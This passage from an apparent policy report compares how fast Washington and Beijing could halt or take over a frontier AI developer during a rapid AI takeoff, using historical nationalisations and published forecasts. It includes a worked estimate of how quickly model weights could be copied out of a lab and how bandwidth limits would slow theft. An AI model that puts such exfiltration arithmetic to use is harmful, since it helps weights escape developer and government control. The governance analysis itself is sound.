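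None of these proposals, as described so far, would let officials replace a developer's managers or direct its research. A president who wanted to do either would still need the company's consent, a new Act of Congress, or an untested reading of an old law.

The proposals would also take time to have any effect. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which has improved the prospects for AI legislation. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, or around July 2028 if it became law in January 2027.

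## Would Beijing be faster than Washington during a rapid takeoff?

Either government could probably block a frontier AI developer's model release within a day. If both decided at the same time to run a developer themselves, Chinese officials would probably take control first, because executives in China would find it harder to refuse. But the earlier takeovers give little reason to expect Beijing to decide first, and officials in either country might struggle to keep a seized laboratory working well.

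### What a government would need to control

To control an AI developer in practice, a government needs to hold its model weights, its compute, its staff and its decisions about releasing models. It could lose each of them quickly or slowly:

| | Lost within hours | Lost within days | Lost within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief copies them, or an employee publishes them | A partner company moves its copy abroad | Rivals build better models |
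| Compute | A cloud company suspends the account | A training run fails and the remaining staff cannot restart it | Suppliers send new chips to rivals |
| Staff | Managers refuse to hand over passwords | Leading researchers resign | The others slow down or join rivals |
| Release decisions | An employee puts a model online | A judge suspends the government's order | A rival releases an equally capable model |

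Weights can leave a company fastest. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast, describe a leading model's weights as a file of several terabytes. Suppose that a model has 2 trillion parameters and that each takes up one byte. The file then holds 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, copying it takes:

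16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which would give security staff time to notice. An outside thief would also have to break in first, which may take months of preparation. But an employee could already have access, so officials who arrive a few hours after news of a seizure gets out may be too late to stop the theft.

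Compute is hard to steal, but redirecting it takes time. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a leading laboratory, the blogger jhallard estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government could hand existing data centres to another developer within weeks, while orders for new chips take months or years. A developer that rents its machines also depends on the cloud company, which can see some of what happens on them.

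A government that only wants to stop a model must control the release decisions and the compute, and be confident that nobody else has a copy of the weights. It also needs the staff if it wants to run the laboratory.

### Three assumed takeoffs

Nobody knows how long a rapid takeoff would last, so we consider lengths of 30, 90 and 365 days. We also assume that the first documented sign of danger appears on the first day. A government then gains control in time only if its warning period plus its time to control is shorter than the takeoff.

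The table shows the results of this test for the seven main cases. It also shows the time between the last emergency, such as a bank run, and each takeover, because a government might ignore earlier signs.

| Company | First sign to control | Takeoffs it would fit | Last emergency to control | Takeoffs it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania | 4 days | All three | 4 days, from the attempt to give up the company | All three |
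| Rosneft Deutschland | 177 days | 365 days | About 32 days, from the first tips about its cash | 90 and 365 days |
| Northern Rock | 193 days | 365 days | 161 days, from the start of the run | 365 days |
| Anbang | About 8 months | 365 days | No clear emergency | Unknown |
| AIG | About 12 months | 365 days at best | 4 days, from its call for help | All three |
| Baoshang Bank | About 24 months | None | 1 day, from the failed debt sale | All three |
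| Nine Tomorrow Group firms | About 42 months | None | No clear emergency | Unknown |

Only the German takeover of Gazprom Germania was fast enough, measured from the first sign of trouble, to fit within a takeoff of 30 or 90 days. Anbang is the only Chinese case that took no more than a year by that measure. Baoshang is the fastest case of all when measured from the last emergency, but Chinese regulators had already been dealing with the bank for two years, and a 30-day takeoff would leave no time for such preparation.

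Disputes over compensation would outlast all but perhaps the longest takeoff. None of the seven settlement periods ended within 90 days, and only Gazprom Germania's could have ended within a year. Court orders could still come early enough to matter. Judge Lin took 23 days to block one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, which would leave a week of a 30-day takeoff. The Supreme Court's decision on the steel mills came after 55 days, which would be too late for a 30-day takeoff but would leave more than a month of a 90-day one.

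Short delays also cost more in a short takeoff. Suppose that each of the three takeoffs contains three years of progress at the ordinary pace, or 1,095 days:

ordinary progress during a delay = length of the delay × 1,095 ÷ length of the takeoff

The British Treasury took five days to gain control of Northern Rock after deciding to nationalise it. In those five days, AI would make about two weeks of ordinary progress in a 365-day takeoff, two months in a 90-day takeoff, and six months in a 30-day takeoff. Differences in how quickly a government takes control could therefore matter a great deal for an AI developer, though they hardly mattered for a bank.

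The formula is based on steady progress, but progress would probably be uneven. *AI 2027* considers a case in which research would take five to ten years to reach its limits at the normal pace but runs 100 times faster. It would then reach them in about 18 to 37 days, after which progress would slow sharply.

### What AI agents can do in 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof that settled a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

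AIG's board accepted the American government's terms about four days after the company asked for help, and Germany also took four days to gain control of Gazprom Germania. Agents working at OpenAI's pace would have finished a run before either government had control. Eight such runs would fit back to back into 30 days, 24 into 90 days and 99 into a year.

This measures how fast AI can do research, but a takeoff would probably be slower. A computer can check a proof line by line, but researchers can judge a new training method only by trying it, which takes time on a limited number of chips.

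The result also shows how a government could miss the start of a takeoff. OpenAI used an internal system, so officials who watched only public launches would not have known what it could do until the announcement.

### Which government could stop a developer sooner?

Washington has the better record. After a Commerce Department letter in June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). No Chinese order that switched off a leading model in this way has become public.

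Beijing's restrictions on AI exports took much longer to prepare. Reuters reported the talks with developers on 8 July, up to a month after they began, and the ministries published their draft 100 days after the report. At that pace, even the draft would have come too late in a 90-day takeoff. But officials faced no emergency, and the draft covered far more than one company.

By 22 October, six days after the draft came out, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The news came from an account affiliated with state media, which had an interest in showing that the new system worked smoothly.

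A developer banned from releasing a model could still use it to build the next one, which could be the most dangerous use in a rapid takeoff. To prevent that, officials would have to cut off the compute or monitor what the researchers did with it. A Chinese city could try to requisition the data centre under the emergency law. The US government has no equally direct power. It could ask a cloud company to suspend the developer's account, or order the suspension using the Defense Production Act's allocation power, which is largely untested.

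Washington has therefore shown that it can halt a release within a day, while Beijing has the clearer legal route to halting internal research.

### The case that Beijing could run one sooner

Chinese officials started restricting researchers' movements before any crisis. In May 2026, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said that some founders, executives and researchers at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as for their rank or employer.

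Since 15 September, officials have also been able to stop citizens who break technology export rules from leaving China, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Some executives' spouses and children now need approval even for short trips, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. It is unclear how many people these measures cover, but the government could keep those people in the country without delay.

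Courts would also be less of an obstacle for Beijing. An owner who followed every step of China's official procedure would wait about a year for a final judgment, longer than the two fastest of the three takeoffs would last. American officials would have to expect a lawsuit within days.

Beijing can also influence AI developers through state investment. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that the state AI fund invested in DeepSeek to coordinate the company's work with the rest of the Chinese AI industry. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. After a takeover, Beijing could more easily keep a developer supplied if the developer relied on Chinese chips, since no foreign government could cut them off.

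But state shareholders can also slow a government down. Zhang warns that Washington might hesitate to intervene against an AI laboratory if it owned shares in the company. The same could be true in China, where state-owned firms paid billions of yuan for shares in DeepSeek and would lose money if a takeover failed.

### The case against Beijing

Beijing's powers help only after its leaders have decided to act, and Chinese regulators were slow to decide in all three earlier cases, even though they already had a statute for taking over financial firms. They have no such statute for technology companies.

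Poor coordination could also delay a takeover. The takeover of Baoshang surprised the banking regulator, even though the law gave that regulator the decision. Taking over an AI laboratory would involve still more agencies. The talks with developers in the summer of 2026 already involved the commerce ministry and the state planning agency, and the cyberspace regulator oversees public launches. A few leaders could decide quickly by leaving most of these agencies out, but then the officials who had to run the laboratory might know nothing about it.

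The travel restrictions may give officials more control over the workforce but also weaken it. According to ThePrint, they could make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and retain people, and ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers.

### The case for and against Washington

American officials may know more about the most advanced models before a crisis. The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (summer 2026) reports that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China. The leading American developers also let a government centre test their models. The essay found no evidence of similarly deep ties between Chinese laboratories and the military, though they could easily stay secret.

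This access might shorten the warning period. But the voluntary framework of June 2026 gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its release, and in the shortest of the three takeoffs, a single review could last the entire takeoff.

The US government can also act before its agencies have agreed on a policy. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, intelligence agencies, the White House and technology companies improvised the June restriction on Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned officials that users might be able to get around the safeguards on Fable 5, one of the two models. Anthropic said the problem was limited. The essay could not establish who had the authority to decide, and concluded that the United States risks leaving laboratories alone until a crisis forces it to intervene hastily on weak legal grounds.

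The officials' improvisation worked in June because they needed only one action from Anthropic, which it could take by switching off a service. Running a laboratory would take much more. Unless the company consented, as AIG's board did, officials would have to rely on laws that no president has used in this way.

### Steering before seizure

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would steer an AI developer long before it seized one. Chinese officials can already influence a company through licences, government contracts, access to compute and informal guidance, so they have less need to own it. They also have a reason to avoid ownership, because China's AI industry depends on private firms competing for talented people, and a state takeover could drive those people away.

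The essay lists several events that might push Beijing further:

- a vital developer refuses to follow the state's guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- a war or military crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan;
- an American laboratory reaches a dangerous level of capability while China still depends on private firms that do not share the state's aims;
- Chinese developers move too much of their computing abroad.

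Even then, according to the essay, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions. They would formally take over a developer only if these measures failed.

This fits the history fairly well. Officials worked inside Anbang for eight months before taking it over, and at HNA and Evergrande they left the founders in place. During a takeoff, if Chinese leaders could get what they wanted from a developer by telephone, they would have control almost immediately, without a takeover. But if the founder quietly disobeyed, the leaders might not notice for several weeks, and in a 30-day takeoff they would have no time for a second attempt.

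The argument is weaker as a contrast between the two countries, because Washington has also begun to influence AI developers without transferring ownership, through the June letter, the voluntary framework and the talks about buying shares in AI companies. Beijing started earlier, though, and has more ways to do this.

### Would a seized laboratory keep working?

jhallard argues that a leading AI laboratory is much more fragile than a steel mill. No recipe exists for training a better model. Success depends on judgement that a small number of researchers have built up over years of experiments and never fully written down, so a government can seize the files and still not have it. Many of these researchers are already rich and care strongly about how people use AI. Californian law also lets them join a competitor whenever they like.

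jhallard then imagines a government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's safety restrictions. The company obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors become nervous, the government steps in with loans and demands board seats, and customers drift away. In the end the government controls a company that is no longer among the leaders.

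This is a thought experiment, and its author chose each step. The British steel mills and the German refineries kept working under new management, but they depended far less on a few people's unwritten knowledge. The scenario also assumes a hostile takeover of a single company. Researchers who believed that a rapid takeoff was under way and dangerous might choose to stay and help.

jhallard also raises an objection to the argument. Developers are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. A government would struggle to coerce a laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers, but it has decades of experience with companies run by 15 executives. Staff would have the least leverage in a rapid takeoff, because AI systems would then be doing much of the research themselves. If so, a laboratory would be easiest to run by force at the moment when a government most wanted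 to run it.

But the objection may go too far. Someone still has to decide which experiments get the compute and whether the results are safe to use, and officials could not easily replace those people. jhallard thinks a last group of perhaps 50 people might keep their leverage indefinitely.

The length of the takeoff also matters. The decline in jhallard's scenario takes many months, so a laboratory seized during a 30-day takeoff might finish its current model before most of the damage appeared. In a 365-day takeoff, the departures and delays would have time to build up, and a government would do better to win the staff over.

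### Earlier forecasts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. According to the blog post *Deep Dive · AI & National Security*, he predicted that the US government would eventually nationalise the development of advanced AI. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that unless American laboratories became much more secure, China would have a clear path to catching up once its leaders recognised the importance of advanced AI.

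By December 2026 the US government had not nationalised any leading developer, though the idea had become less unusual. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. In his essay, Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right.

*Soft Nationalization*, a rival forecast, predicted that the US government would add controls one after another as security worries grew, and would fully nationalise developers only as a last resort. This is closer to what has happened. It was also a safer prediction, because almost any new rule would count in its favour, and there has not yet been a real takeoff to test it.

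*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made a more precise forecast about China. In its story, the Chinese leader begins to nationalise AI research in the middle of 2026. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective around one company, "DeepCent", and share their methods and data. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of the country's new chips go to a special zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

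The forecast was right about when Beijing's interest would grow. Officials restricted researchers' travel, reversed the sale of Manus and discussed export limits with developers between April and July 2026. But as far as outsiders can tell, the merger has not happened. Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek still compete with one another, and DeepSeek's founder raised billions from private investors without giving up control.

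Even in the story, bringing Chinese research together takes about a year. If that estimate is realistic, Beijing could not build such a collective during a 30- or 90-day takeoff. It would have to start well before anyone could be sure a takeoff was coming.

### The country in the lead would decide first

A rapid takeoff would probably begin in an American laboratory. By jhallard's estimate, American developers were about seven months ahead of their Chinese rivals in early 2026. AsiaOne reported in October that US export controls on chips had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Some Chinese models have come close, however, and Reuters wrote in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was approaching the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost.

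A seven-month American lead is longer than two of the three assumed takeoffs. An American developer could complete a 90-day takeoff before any Chinese company reached the starting point. Beijing could then take over DeepSeek within an hour, but that would not affect the American model it was worried about. Beijing's speed would matter more in a slower takeoff, or if Chinese spies had stolen the American weights.

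No takeover can recall weights that a developer has already published. In May 2026, according to The Straits Times, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive models. Such rules would have to be in force before a model was released.

Governments could still slow dangerous research that uses a published model by watching the largest data centres. Anyone can download the weights, but few organisations can afford to run 10,000 copies of a large model for several days. Officials could do little about smaller uses.

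### A fast seizure could be a bad one

A government that has only days to decide may seize the wrong developer or misunderstand what it has seized. Officials can easily see test scores and completed safety forms but, as jhallard points out, they have difficulty telling which research team is likely to lead in six months or why one laboratory's methods work better than another's.

If the government seized one AI developer, investors might stop funding the others, which would weaken the American lead that the seizure was meant to protect. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues against any government ownership, including partial stakes, because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical ideas to support, and competition would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and general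 rules. His objection to ownership is reasonable when the ownership is permanent, but it is weaker against a short intervention to prevent a disaster.

A sudden takeover could also alarm the other country. The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing each tend to see the other's control over AI companies as preparation for military use. If American officials took over a laboratory overnight, Chinese leaders might conclude that a weapons project had begun and speed up their own. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use that channel to explain a takeover, but this would help only if the other believed the explanation.

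A government takeover of an AI laboratory could hurt safety work first. In jhallard's scenario, the first people to resign are senior researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. A government that took over a laboratory because it feared a dangerous model might lose the people best able to judge the danger.

Mistakes are easier to correct when officials stop a model than when they take over the company. Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks, with new safeguards. If the Commerce Department had taken over Anthropic and a third of its researchers had resigned, the department could not have restored the company to its earlier state by sending a second letter.
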